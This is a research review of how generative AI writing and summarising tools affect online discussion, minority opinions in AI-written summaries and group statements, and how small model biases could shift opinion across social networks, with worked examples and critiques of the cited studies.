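Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, studied how such tools affect a live conversation. They put 680 Americans into groups of five on a platform resembling Reddit. Each group discussed three subjects for ten minutes each: cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI. In the others, all five members had the same GPT-4o tool, which was a chat assistant, a set of ready-made replies, feedback on drafts, or ideas for starting a conversation.

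All four tools made comments longer. Comments averaged 28.6 words with the chat assistant, compared with 18.8 without AI. People who had the chat assistant or the ready-made replies became more likely to say that AI would encourage them to join online discussions. The conversation starters spread comments more evenly among group members, which could help less common views be heard.

But none of the tools made the discussion seem better to the people in it. Participants with the chat assistant or conversation starters rated other people's comments as less informative and lower in quality than the groups without AI did. Participants with any tool except the ready-made replies also gave lower ratings to the replies they received. In written feedback, 34 participants called the AI's text too generic. This is consistent with homogenisation, but the ratings do not measure how similar the comments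 were.

Møller and colleagues conclude that AI also lowers the quality of later conversation in a thread, even among people who are not using it. The lower ratings are only indirect evidence of this, because everyone in an assisted group had the tool and could have used it to write a reply. Suspicion may also have affected the ratings, since participants in assisted groups thought about 40% of the others had used AI, compared with 14% in the groups without it. A clearer test would give the tool to only two members of each assisted group and compare the other three members' comments with comments from groups without AI.

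The ready-made replies show how the range of opinion could narrow even if a model offers every side. Each time, users saw one reply that agreed with the comment they were answering, one that disagreed and one that was neutral. Of the 1,197 replies they selected, 49% agreed and 21% disagreed. The share that agreed was higher in discussions of basic income (51%) than in discussions of cats and dogs (43%). In a thread where most comments already take one side, favoring agreement would add to the majority. But people may agree just as often without a tool, and agreeing with an unpopular comment supports a minority viewpoint.

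### Comments that people drafted first

In the experiment where GPT-4 helped people write constructive comments, the researchers did not find that the comments became more alike. They compared comments by different people who replied to the same thread from the same stance.

| Measure | Written alone | Written with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of word counts | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Similarity of meaning (embeddings) | 0.41 | 0.42 |
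| Longest sequence of words in common (ROUGE-L) | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Different words as a share of all words in a comment | 0.79 | 0.88 |

Only the last two differences were statistically significant, and both suggest more variety with GPT-4. Length is unlikely to have distorted the comparison, because the two sets of comments were about equally long. But the last measure is of variety within a comment, not between people. On Change.org, the vocabulary within each petition became more varied while petitions became more like each other.

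The comparison is also weak evidence about the range of opinion, because it covered only pairs of people on the same side. If GPT-4 moved supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage toward the same middle position, the two sides could become harder to tell apart even if the comments within each side stayed as varied as before.

The researchers suggest that they found no homogenisation because people had to write at least 20 words before asking for help. The Change.org result fits this explanation, since that tool produces a whole petition from a short description. But the two studies also differ in the model, the kind of text and the measure of similarity.

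In a better test, Röttger and colleagues had all participants write a full paragraph and randomly varied what the model received. When it received only a number for how strongly the writer agreed with a statement, the AI version changed readers' impressions of the writer by an average of 10.5 points on a 100-point scale. The change was nearly as large with bullet points, at 10.2 points. It was 6.0 points when the model improved the writer's own paragraph and 4.8 when the model rewrote that paragraph.

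So giving the model a full draft may preserve more of what makes a person's writing distinctive than giving it a list of reasons. Some of that is still lost, since models moved students' first drafts in a common direction in the study by Abdulhai and colleagues. Researchers could test the explanation directly by randomly assigning people to draft first or start from the model's text, then comparing comments within and across the two sides.

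### Whether narrower expression leads to narrower thought

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews evidence that models reduce variety in language, perspectives and reasoning. A later version appeared as an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in March 2026, according to an article by Grimmett for the University of Southern California.

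The review traces the problem to several causes. Models tend to produce likely continuations, and their training data overrepresent dominant languages and cultures. Further training on human preferences can reduce variety even more. Millions of people then use the same few models, and developers train new models partly on text from older ones. Sourati and colleagues argue that people gradually absorb the models' habits, so the tools may shape "not only how we write but how we think".

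The evidence for the first half of that claim is stronger. One study that the review draws on covered 880,000 texts. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* reports that this study found model use made writing more uniform but left the core content the same. This supports a loss of variety in style but is not evidence that people's ideas narrowed too.

The review cites the 2023 autocomplete experiment, in which slanted suggestions shifted attitudes, as evidence of an effect on thought. But average opinion can shift without the range narrowing. If three people with attitudes of 1, 3 and 4 on a five-point scale each move up by half a point, they disagree as much as before. Opinions narrow only if the people furthest from the model's position move more than those already close to it.

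The review also cites an experiment by Anderson, Shah and Kreminski in which people produced more ideas with ChatGPT, but the ideas were less diverse. The diversity of ideas reflects thought more directly than writing style does. However, the experiment measured only the ideas people produced while using ChatGPT, and they might have gone back to their own ideas once they stopped. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that the field lacks long-term studies of how reliance on models affects thinking, and leave open whether any changes are reversible.

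A study could test whether writing assistants narrow people's thinking by randomly assigning participants to write with or without an assistant for several months, then asking everyone to write unaided about new subjects. If assistants do narrow thinking, the people who had used one would give a smaller range of reasons and opinions than the others.

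## Minority opinions when a model summarises or mediates a discussion

Even if writers keep their own opinions and reasons, a model can leave out an opinion when it summarises the discussion. When a council receives thousands of comments, its members may see only a summary, and an opinion missing from it is unlikely to influence them.

### Summaries and group statements

Models write both *summaries* and *group statements*. A summary describes what people said, so it should report any disagreement. A group statement proposes something that all the participants could endorse, which is a reason to leave out whatever divides them.

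Suppose a council asks residents whether to move the town library to a larger building on the ring road, and gets ten comments:

1. "Yes, we need more space."
2. "Good plan. You can never park at the old one."
3. "Yes. The children's section is tiny."
4. "In favour. More room for computers."
5. "Yes, if it opens on time."
6. "The old roof leaks. Move."
7. "Yes please, parking is a nightmare."
8. "Yes. The lights in the old building give me migraines."
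9. "No. I don't drive, and no bus goes there."
10. "No. It's the only warm place in town where I can sit for free."

A model might return: "Residents welcome the move, citing the need for more space and easier parking. Some stressed the importance of making the new library accessible to everyone." The summary reads well, but a councillor would not learn from it that anyone opposed the move. It recasts the ninth comment as advice on how to carry out the plan and omits the tenth.

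Lack of room does not explain this, since a summary only four words longer could say, "Eight of ten residents support the move, mainly for space and parking. Two oppose it: one cannot get there, and the other needs somewhere free and warm to sit."

### How much summaries leave out

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes the largest test of this problem, which produced a collection of opinions and ratings called DeliberationBank. The researchers put each of ten questions, on subjects such as tariffs, tipping and vaccination, to 300 Americans, collecting 3,000 opinions. Five models wrote a total of 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and judged a summary, partly on how well it represented their view.

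The researchers used these judgements to train a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict how well a summary would represent someone with a given opinion. They then used it to score summaries by 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Across the ten questions, minority opinions scored an average of 0.036 lower than the rest. One point on the five-point scale that people had used equals 0.125 on DeliberationJudge's scale, so the shortfall is

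0.036 / 0.125 = 0.29 points

The difference was modest, but it was similar for every model (0.031 to 0.040), so choosing a different model would not have removed it. When the researchers picked opinions at random instead, the difference was 0.001.

The 0.036 figure is for opinions that software had identified as unusual. The researchers also collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two of the questions and asked people whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans. The opinions of those who said yes scored up to 0.08 lower on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on how AI had changed people's lives. When software identified the unusual opinions, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04, respectively.

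The two methods found mostly different people, with less than 10% overlap. Some people who felt they were in a minority had written something common, such as that they weren't sure what tariffs would do. The software picked out someone who thought tariffs were good because they restart conversations about race, and someone who used AI to help ferment kombucha. Neither thought their opinion was unusual. Among the library comments, the software might pick the one about migraines, even though the person who wrote it agrees with the majority.

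Neither method directly measures what happens to the less popular side of an argument. On tariffs, the software searched separately for unusual comments among people who expected a positive, negative or neutral effect. People's guesses about what the rest of the country thinks can also be wrong. A more direct test would give a model the views of eight supporters and two opponents, as in the library example, and compare how well the summary represents each side.

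Some of the shortfall may also come from errors in DeliberationJudge's scores. These correlated moderately with people's own ratings, at about 0.48, compared with 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. If DeliberationJudge underrates how well summaries cover unusual opinions, its scores would show a gap even where readers saw none. The comparison with random opinions does not rule this out.

The study found no consistent effect of comment order on summaries. In lists of 500 and 1,000 comments, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B represented early and late comments about equally well. The researchers did not run this check on the other 16 models. However, the paper's introduction lists "order bias" among the models' weaknesses, and *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites the study as evidence that the order of comments affects summaries.

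### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the best-known system for writing group statements, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Their experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. A group of about five people spends roughly 15 minutes on each question, in six steps:

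1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many candidate statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, based on what that person wrote.
4. The software uses the predicted rankings to hold a simulated election. The group then ranks a few of the winning statements, and a real vote decides between them.
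5. Each person privately writes a critique of the statement that won.
6. The model drafts revised statements using the opinions, the winning statement and the critiques, and the group votes again.

Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were trained and could earn a bonus, but they were not professionals. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but no better or worse at including the minority's.

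The critiques helped. In three sets of groups, people chose the revised statement over the first one 64% to 68% of the time. In a separate experiment, revised statements also did better than statements from a version of the machine that had not seen the critiques, so people were not simply favouring whichever statement came later.

### How much weight minorities received

To measure the minority's influence, Tessler and colleagues used embeddings to place every opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then calculated which mixture of the two sides would put the statement where it was:

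statement = w × minority opinions + (1 − w) × majority opinions

Here w is the minority's weight. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the first statements, in proportion to their size, and 0.36 in the revised ones. If the majority's opinions averaged 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the minority's averaged 0.2, the first statement would be at 0.63 and the revised one at 0.58. The researchers suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, which leads the minority to criticise it, and that the revision takes these criticisms into account.

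This measures a statement's position but not the reasons it gives. "Residents cautiously support the move" might be as close to the views of the two people who oppose the library move as a statement that mentions the missing bus. The positions are also approximate, since the positions of people's own opinions explained only 41% of the variation in their survey answers. Because the weights are averages, a minority in any one group may have had much less influence than the average.

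A minority can also gain influence over the text while losing members. In discussions that began with a disagreement, the majority grew 29% to 32% of the time and the minority 20% to 26%. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions did not become more united. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that people moved toward the majority because they had seen more statements on its side. Some may have found the other side's reasons convincing, which is one purpose of deliberation.

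### Whether aiming for agreement pushes out dissent

The Habermas Machine chooses statements by predicting how highly people will rank them. A sentence reporting an objection may lower a statement's ranking among the majority, while a vague sentence about fairness would not. The system could therefore remove dissent even though nobody designed it to.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) reviews several critics who share this concern. Alessandro Volpe argues that Habermas himself did not think discussion should be steered toward consensus, and that steering it this way conflicts with people's freedom to reason together. Nicolás Palomo Hernández points out that choosing what a system should maximise also means choosing what deliberation is for. *The Deliberative Deficit* argues that high ratings show that a model can find wording that people with different views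 like, but not that the discussion improved anyone's reasoning.

The system's developers discuss the issue in a later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). They first presented it in April 2025, and it is not a point-by-point reply to these critics. The developers argue that common ground does not require everyone to hold the same opinion. A statement could read "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", and participants remain free to reject it. The developers add that a different voting rule could give minorities more influence.

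This answers the claim that such a system must produce consensus, but not the concern about which statements its training favours. The developers trained the machine on statements that people had rated or ranked highly. Unless a rule requires it to report disagreements, it will therefore report one only when it predicts that participants would like a statement that includes it.

The developers also acknowledge that the model that predicts rankings may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, which would be like miscounting their votes. They add that in large groups, aiming for endorsement might lead to "short, bland statements that say little of substance". The experiments only covered groups of about five people.

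For larger groups, they suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table and then combining the statements in stages. They have not tested this, and it could disadvantage a minority spread thinly across the tables. If 50 of the residents share an objection and each sits at a different table, each is outnumbered nine to one. If every table's statement then leaves out the objection, it never reaches the second stage.

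### A veto in proportion to a group's size

The weights of 0.29 and 0.36 describe what happened on average. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, propose a guarantee that would apply to every discussion. It comes from social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences into one decision, where it goes by the name *proportional veto core*. A set of people can block a statement if

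their share of the group + the share of possible statements they all prefer > 1

For example, 30% of the participants can block a statement if they all prefer more than 70% of the possible statements to it. A larger minority can block it by agreeing on fewer alternatives.

The two opponents of the library move are 20% of the group, so they can block a statement if they both prefer more than 80% of the other possible statements. They could probably block "Residents support the move, and the objectors should learn to drive". They might not be able to block "Residents support the move" if many of the others were even worse for them. The guarantee protects a minority from the statements it dislikes most, but does not ensure that its objection appears in the chosen statement.

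The Habermas Machine's voting rule, the Schulze method, offers no such protection. Chooi and colleagues imagine a model that drafts 99 neutral statements and one statement that insults a minority. The Schulze method is designed so that near-identical candidates don't split the vote, so if voters see the neutral statements as interchangeable, the insult wins as soon as a slight majority prefers it. Under the proposed guarantee, even a small minority could block it, because 99% of the alternatives are better for them.

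A simple procedure can meet the guarantee with high probability. A model drafts a large sample of statements, and randomly chosen participants take turns removing the one they like least until one remains. The number of statements needed depends on how strict the guarantee is, not on how many people take part, so the procedure could work for a whole city.

Chooi and colleagues tested several voting rules, using a model to simulate 100 voters and write 100 statements per topic. They measured how far each winning statement fell short of the guarantee, with 0 meaning that the statement fully met it. On abortion, the average shortfall was 0.001 for a veto-based rule and 0.011 for the Schulze method. Picking the statement with the most first choices averaged 0.087, which was worse than picking one at random (0.061).

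They also asked GPT to write common-ground statements. On abortion, these scored between 0.003 and 0.010 with a mixed set of simulated voters. When all the voters were conservative, the scores worsened to between 0.11 and 0.28, compared with 0.18 for a random statement. The model did best when given descriptions of the voters and worst when given only the topic. A model's default common-ground statement can therefore suit a mixed population but be far from what a particular community would accept. Real voters might react differently.

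The guarantee also depends on which statements the model drafts. The library's opponents can veto a statement only if they prefer more than 80% of the alternatives to it, so they cannot use their veto to secure a statement that mentions the missing bus if only one in ten does. Chooi and colleagues say that the source of the statements must be broadly acceptable to the voters, and they suggest, among other things, drafting statements from the perspective of randomly chosen participants.

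### Adding arguments that nobody has made

A model can also broaden a discussion while it is happening. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) introduces ArgumentBot, which compares a conversation with a list of arguments to find those nobody has mentioned. After two, five and eight minutes, it picks one of these at random and posts it as a question beginning "Have you considered".

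The researchers tested the bot in two randomised experiments in the United Kingdom, with 1,786 and 2,611 people. Groups of four or five spent ten minutes discussing whether healthcare should use AI. In the first experiment, groups with the bot made an average of 16.2 distinct arguments, compared with 14.7 without it. In the second, groups made 17.4 when the bot appeared as a moderator and 16.6 when it appeared as an AI moderator, compared with 15.4 without it. These counts exclude the bot's own messages, and the increases range from about 8% to 13%. When the bot appeared as an ordinary participant in the second experiment, it had no significant effect on the number of arguments each person made.

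The bot posted three arguments per discussion, and groups gained at most two. People may have only repeated or answered what the bot said, or its questions may have prompted them to come up with their own ideas. The experiments do not distinguish between these possibilities.

The wider range of arguments did not make people feel better represented. Participation was no more balanced with the bot. In the second experiment, people in three of the four versions rated the discussion 0.15 to 0.19 standard deviations lower on how well it represented different views, including their own. The researchers suggest that the bot may have interrupted the conversation, and that ten minutes left little time for extra arguments.

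Vuk and colleagues compiled ArgumentBot's list from a survey of 66 experts and left out fringe opinions. The bot can therefore add a respectable argument that a group has overlooked, but not an opinion that the experts never mentioned.

Having a model write the list could make this worse. *DOCKET* (2026) compares comments written by models with comments that people and organisations sent to US government agencies about proposed rules. About 60% of the models' claims concerned procedure, compared with 16% of the human claims. Only 0.8% of the models' claims drew on experience. A model asked to list objections to the library move might suggest a longer consultation, but would be less likely to mention someone who goes there to keep warm.

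### Design choices that decide whether minority opinions survive

The choice of model seems to matter less than the procedure around it. All 18 models in DeliberationBank had a similar shortfall, whereas a single round of critiques raised the minority's weight in the Habermas Machine's statements. Short texts can also cover a wide range of views. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), model-written statements of at most 200 tokens generally covered more of the views within a Swiss political party than the party's own press releases did, although the lawmakers holding those views were simulated.

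One important choice is whether the model has to settle disagreements while it writes. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) studied this with film reviews. In about 40% of the films, critics openly disagreed about at least one aspect, such as the plot or the pacing. In one method, software recorded each critic's verdict on each aspect and combined the verdicts with a fixed formula before a model turned the result into prose. This method worked consistently across models. When the models had to combine the reviews themselves, strong ones such as GPT-5 could do well, but others did much worse.

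A separate step makes the decision visible, but its formula can still leave out a minority. Aghaebe and colleagues' formula looks for the overall verdict that conflicts least with the individual ones. If a council simply added up the conflicts over the library, "in favour" would conflict with two people and "against" with eight, so the formula would choose "in favour" and drop the opponents' view before the model started writing. To keep that view, the formula has to pass on the eight-to-two split and the reasons on each side.

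Another choice is whether to produce a single text at all. Pol.is, a discussion platform described in *Habermolt* (2026), has people vote on each other's comments and maps the groups that form, so a minority appears as a separate cluster. A council could also publish a selection of the original comments. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) discusses a rule for this called *justified representation*. It applies to any set of people who all approve of the same comment and who make up at least

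number of people / number of comments selected

At least one of them must approve of a comment in the selection. If the council picks five of the ten library comments, the threshold is 10 / 5 = 2, so the two opponents qualify if they both approve of the same comment. If it picks four, the threshold is 2.5 and they no longer qualify. Whether a minority is guaranteed representation can therefore depend on how many comments are selected.

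When a discussion has to produce a single text, someone has to require that text to include dissent. Zaghouani proposes that every group statement cover at least one minority criticism and include a line naming any unresolved conflict. Participants would be able to trace each clause to the comments it is based on and challenge any clause that misrepresents what they said. Nobody has tested the full proposal, and tracing clauses to comments could make people less candid about sensitive subjects.

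Zaghouani illustrates the right to challenge with an imagined discussion of city transport, in which 12 of 200 people ask for wheelchair-accessible vehicles and the draft mentions only "inclusive design". That phrase doesn't cover the request, but the other 188 might think it does. The 12 are the most likely to notice the omission, so they need to see the draft while it can still be changed.

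## How small shifts can add up across a social network

A rewriting tool often changes a post only slightly, but the change may affect what people who read the post write next. Tsirtsis and colleagues used an equation from sociology to estimate how far a network's average opinion could move if many of its users had the same tool.

### How people influence each other

The equation comes from the *Friedkin-Johnsen model*, which Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Each person in the model has a fixed starting opinion and a current opinion that changes. At every step, the person's current opinion becomes a mixture of their starting opinion and the current opinions of their neighbours, meaning the people they follow or are friends with. The weight on the starting opinion is the person's *stubbornness*, written λ.

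Suppose someone dislikes a proposed congestion charge and starts at 0.2, on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Their neighbours average 0.6. If the person's stubbornness is 0.3, their next opinion is

0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.48

By the next step, the neighbours will have moved too, so the calculation starts again with new numbers.

Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025), in *Opinion Dynamics*, describe the starting opinion as private and the current one as what the person expresses in public. Under that description, the equation predicts what people say, and the average could change a lot without any change in private attitudes. Tsirtsis and colleagues treat the current opinion as the one a user puts into a draft, which could be the user's private opinion or only the one they express in public.

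### Adding a writing tool

In the version by Tsirtsis and colleagues, people see their neighbours' opinions only after a language model has altered them. In the simplest case, the edit moves every opinion x part of the way toward a fixed point ν:

f(x) = m x + (1 − m) ν

Here m is the share of the original opinion that remains. If m is 0.8 and ν is 0.7, a post at 0.2 becomes 0.30 and a post at 0.9 becomes 0.86. The researchers call ν the neutral point because a post already at ν doesn't change, although an opinion of 0.7 is clearly in favour.

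A person's next opinion is then

λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average of neighbours' opinions after editing

With a stubbornness of 0.3, a person's opinion becomes a mix of 30% their starting opinion, 56% their neighbours' real opinions and 14% the neutral point. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the tool to an "invisible neighbor" that everyone on the network shares and whose opinion never changes.

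### Why a small push grows

Suppose the average starting opinion is 0.45, slightly against. Editing everyone's opinion once would move the average by

(1 − m) × (ν − 0.45) = 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05

This is the *one-off bias*. Tsirtsis and colleagues prove that if everyone is equally stubborn and influence is balanced, the long-run shift in the average is

one-off bias × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

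= 0.05 × 0.7 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2)

= 0.05 × 1.59 = 0.08

The average therefore settles near 0.53, on the other side of the midpoint. Influence is balanced when everyone has the same total influence on others, as when friends influence each other equally. Under these conditions the average would stay at 0.45 without the tool, so the edits cause the whole shift.

The first step moves the average by only 0.035, to 0.485, because people keep 30% of their starting opinion. They then write new posts based on their new opinions, and the tool moves those posts too. The average reaches 0.505 after the second step and 0.516 after the third, and each increase is 56% of the one before. The neutral point has only 14% of the direct weight, but it accounts for 32% of the average opinion in the long run because people also pass its influence on to each other.

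This effect is weaker when people are more stubborn. With these edits, the long-run shift is larger than the one-off bias only if stubbornness is below about 0.44. The steps have no fixed length, so the equation cannot show whether the shift would take weeks or years.

An average can cross the midpoint without anyone changing sides. Suppose 60 people start at 0.25, 40 start at 0.75, and everyone reads everyone else equally. The table shows where they end up.

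| | Without the tool | With the tool | With the tool, as readers see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 opponents | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| 40 supporters | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

All 60 opponents are still slightly against, so a vote would have the same result with or without the tool. But their edited posts are slightly in favour, so a reader would see no opposition in a network where most people are opposed.

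### Simulations on real networks

Influence is rarely balanced on a real network, and only some people use a writing tool. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore ran simulations on real connections between users of three sites. Most of their results come from a Twitter network of 81,306 users and almost 1.8 million follower links. They got similar results on a Facebook network of 4,039 users and a Google Plus network of 107,614 users.

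The simulations used real social connections and invented opinions. In the main simulations, each user had a 40% chance of leaning in favour, so the average opinion started at about 0.45, and stubbornness averaged 0.3. The researchers chose some users at random to have all their opinions edited. For the edits, they replaced the straight-line formula with curves based on how Google's Gemma 3 12B had changed real posts, as scored by their text classifiers. They ran each simulation for 100 steps and repeated it 20 times.

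Gemma's edits favoured abortion. Without the tool, the average opinion on abortion stayed on the "against" side, but it became more favourable as the share of users with the tool grew. The same pattern held across topics, and the average shifted more where the edits were more biased. On the Twitter and Google Plus networks, the average opinion settled even though some individual opinions never did.

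The researchers then varied how stubborn users were and how many leaned each way, with 60% of users having the tool. Across many simulated populations, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. In the straight-line version, the multiplier cannot exceed (1 − λ) / λ, where λ is stubbornness. This limit is 2.3 for a stubbornness of 0.3, and a multiplier of 8.9 would require a stubbornness of about 0.1 or less. The limit does not strictly apply to Gemma's curved edits, but the highest multipliers probably come from populations that hardly hold on to their starting opinions.

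A large multiplier can also produce only a small shift if the one-off bias is small. With a bias of 0.01, a multiplier of 8.9 moves the average by about 0.09, roughly the same as in the worked example.

### Raising or burying a minority opinion

The shift was largest when the two sides were nearly equal and the edits favoured the slightly smaller one. In those cases the tool helped a minority opinion gain support, because which side the edits favour depends on the language model, not on how many people hold each view.

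The same process can make a minority opinion less visible. If opponents of abortion were the minority, edits that favour abortion would weaken an opinion that was already outnumbered. Gemma's edits pushed against atheism, so in a mostly religious network they would make atheist opinions even harder to find. To tell whether a tool's bias threatens minority viewpoints, a platform also needs to know what each community thinks.

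The straight-line formula would give a different result for which minorities gain most. With that formula, the shift keeps growing as the favoured side gets smaller, because the average is further from the neutral point. The results probably differ because Gemma's edits do not pull every post by the same proportion.

In the straight-line version, the tool also pulls down anyone above the neutral point, so a very strong supporter of the favoured side sounds more like a moderate one. The equation reduces each opinion to a single number, so it cannot show what happens to unusual reasons or mixed positions.

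### How one instruction changed X's "Explain this post"

To audit X's "Explain this post" button, which uses Grok to give readers background on a post, Tsirtsis and colleagues took 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts from 2016 that were still online, with no more than one from any account. X publishes the instructions it gives Grok for this feature, so the researchers could send the same instructions through Grok's programming interface. Grok returned three claims for each post, and they repeated the request five times:

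78 posts × 3 claims × 5 repeats = 1,170 claims

Another language model, GPT-5.4, then classified each claim as for abortion, against it or neutral. For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post's side and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most claims supported the post's side and 4% opposed it.

The researchers measured this difference as a *support bias*:

share of claims supporting pro-life posts − share of claims supporting pro-choice posts

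The estimate was 24 percentage points (95% credible interval 9 to 38). Grok was also 4 points more likely to contradict pro-choice posts than pro-life ones.

This gap could reflect differences between the posts rather than bias in Grok. The pro-life posts might have made more factual claims, for example, which would make supporting information easier to find. The researchers therefore removed each of X's four guidelines in turn and tested the same posts again. Under one guideline, Grok should provide "truthful and based insights" and challenge "mainstream narratives if necessary". Including it raised the support bias by 0.20 (0.11 to 0.28). Without it, neither bias was statistically significant. Because the posts were the same each time, differences between them cannot explain this change.

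The guideline doesn't mention abortion and also tells Grok to "remain objective", so X may not have intended any effect on the subject. The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026) presents the result as an example of how a small decision by a platform can affect public debate.

The audit covered one topic and a small set of old posts, and it relied on a language model to judge the claims. It also did not measure what readers thought afterward. But it shows that outsiders can trace a bias to its source if they have the platform's instructions. Without the instructions, auditors could still find a bias like Grok's but would struggle to explain it. Velez and colleagues similarly argue that independent audits could detect covert persuasion by chatbots, since the persuasion has to appear in what the chatbots write.

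### How often people use the tool

In the main simulations, the tool edits every opinion of the people who use it. Real users may use it only for a few important posts and write the rest themselves. The table repeats the worked example with different shares of posts edited, assuming that the tool's users are a random sample of the network.

| Posts edited | One-off bias | Multiplier | Long-run average |
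|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.050 | 1.59 | 0.530 |
| 60% | 0.030 | 1.82 | 0.505 |
| 30% | 0.015 | 2.05 | 0.481 |
| 10% | 0.005 | 2.23 | 0.461 |

The average no longer crosses the midpoint when 30% of posts are edited, and it hardly moves at 10%, even though the multiplier is highest there.

LinkedIn's experience suggests that 60% would be high for some sites. Ryan Roslansky, the company's chief executive, said its post-polishing tool was "not as popular as I thought it would be", according to Entrepreneur. He said members risked being called out for posts that sounded AI-generated, which could hurt their professional reputation. On Change.org, by contrast, a language model probably wrote more than half of the petitions by people who had access to the site's tool.

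When people use an AI tool, they often leave its text unchanged. In the main experiment by Röttger and colleagues, writers edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of the edits were small. Warning them that AI could make their opinions seem more extreme didn't reliably make them edit more.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also tried a version in which people use the tool less as their opinions get stronger, and become less stubborn as their neighbours' posts move away from their starting opinion. They report a larger shift when strong opinions reduced use of the tool more sharply, and when disagreement reduced stubbornness less. Both findings reverse those of the main simulations, in which more use and less stubbornness increased the shift. They don't explain this, but they may have mixed up the two settings, since swapping them would make the results agree.

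### How readers respond to edited posts

The equation assumes that readers give an edited opinion as much weight as an unedited one. Some readers are suspicious of AI text. Fortune (2026) reported in August that a million people had clicked LinkedIn's new "seems like AI slop" button. But readers can only discount a post if they suspect that a language model worked on it, and a lightly edited post may not give them reason to.

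Suspicion may not affect persuasion much either. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that AI labels had no effect on persuasion in the experiment on policy messages, even though most participants believed the labels.

Readers who don't know that AI edited a post may give it more weight. Röttger and colleagues had 7,996 people rate their agreement with political statements before and after reading a paragraph about each one. AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than human-written ones. The difference was 2.87 points for the paragraphs where AI had most changed how the writer came across, and close to zero where it had changed this least. In a separate experiment with real money, readers also trusted the writers of AI-assisted paragraphs slightly more.

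If this happens on social networks, the equation understates the influence of heavily edited posts. It also leaves out any effect on the writers themselves, even though the autocomplete experiments found that biased suggestions shifted their attitudes.

### When edits don't all push the same way

Each simulation used a single language model for everyone, so all the edits on a topic had the same bias. On a real network, people can paste in text from many tools. This difference might matter less than it seems, because the nine language models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested had largely similar biases, though of different sizes.

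Edits can also push the two sides apart. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, AI assistance made writers seem more extreme. The straight-line formula cannot produce this when m is below 1, because opinions then always move toward the neutral point.

Making everyone sound more extreme might seem fair to both sides, but it favours the larger one. Take the 60 opponents at 0.25 and the 40 supporters at 0.75, and suppose the tool moves their posts to 0.20 and 0.80. The average falls from 0.45 to 0.44, because more people moved down than up. Setting m to 1.2 and ν to 0.5 reproduces these edits, and the same calculation as before gives a multiplier of

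0.7 / (0.3 + 0.7 × (1 − 1.2)) = 4.4

The average would therefore settle near 0.41, further from the minority's position than if nobody had used the tool. A tool that is not biased toward either side could still leave the minority worse off.

### Evidence from real populations

The results from Tsirtsis and colleagues show what would happen if people influenced each other as the equation describes. The researchers did not measure opinion changes on a real network, which they say would take a large study of users on an online platform.

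Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, report that experiments have supported the Friedkin-Johnsen model in small and medium-sized groups. The model is much harder to test in a network of 80,000 people, because news, advertising and events outside the site can change opinions at the same time.

Similar models have done badly at predicting opinion in whole countries. In *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models*, Moor-Smith and Carpentras (2026) fitted four of them to early waves of the European Social Survey, but all four failed to predict later waves. Most did best during fitting when the researchers set them to predict no change, which is no better than copying the previous survey. The Friedkin-Johnsen model was not among the four, so this is a reason for caution rather than a direct test of that model.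 The surveys also did not record who influenced whom, whereas the simulations take this from real connections.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects in AI persuasion studies have not appeared in the real world, even though political campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to the same technology. The eight-week chatbot experiment by Velez and colleagues fits this view, since repeated small pushes showed no sign of adding up.

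But that experiment tested whether pushes accumulate within one person. Its participants each talked to a chatbot separately, so it couldn't detect an effect that grows as people read each other's posts. The lack of an observed shift is also weak evidence about writing tools, because a change of a few hundredths on the opinion scale would be hard to distinguish from the effect of a news story.

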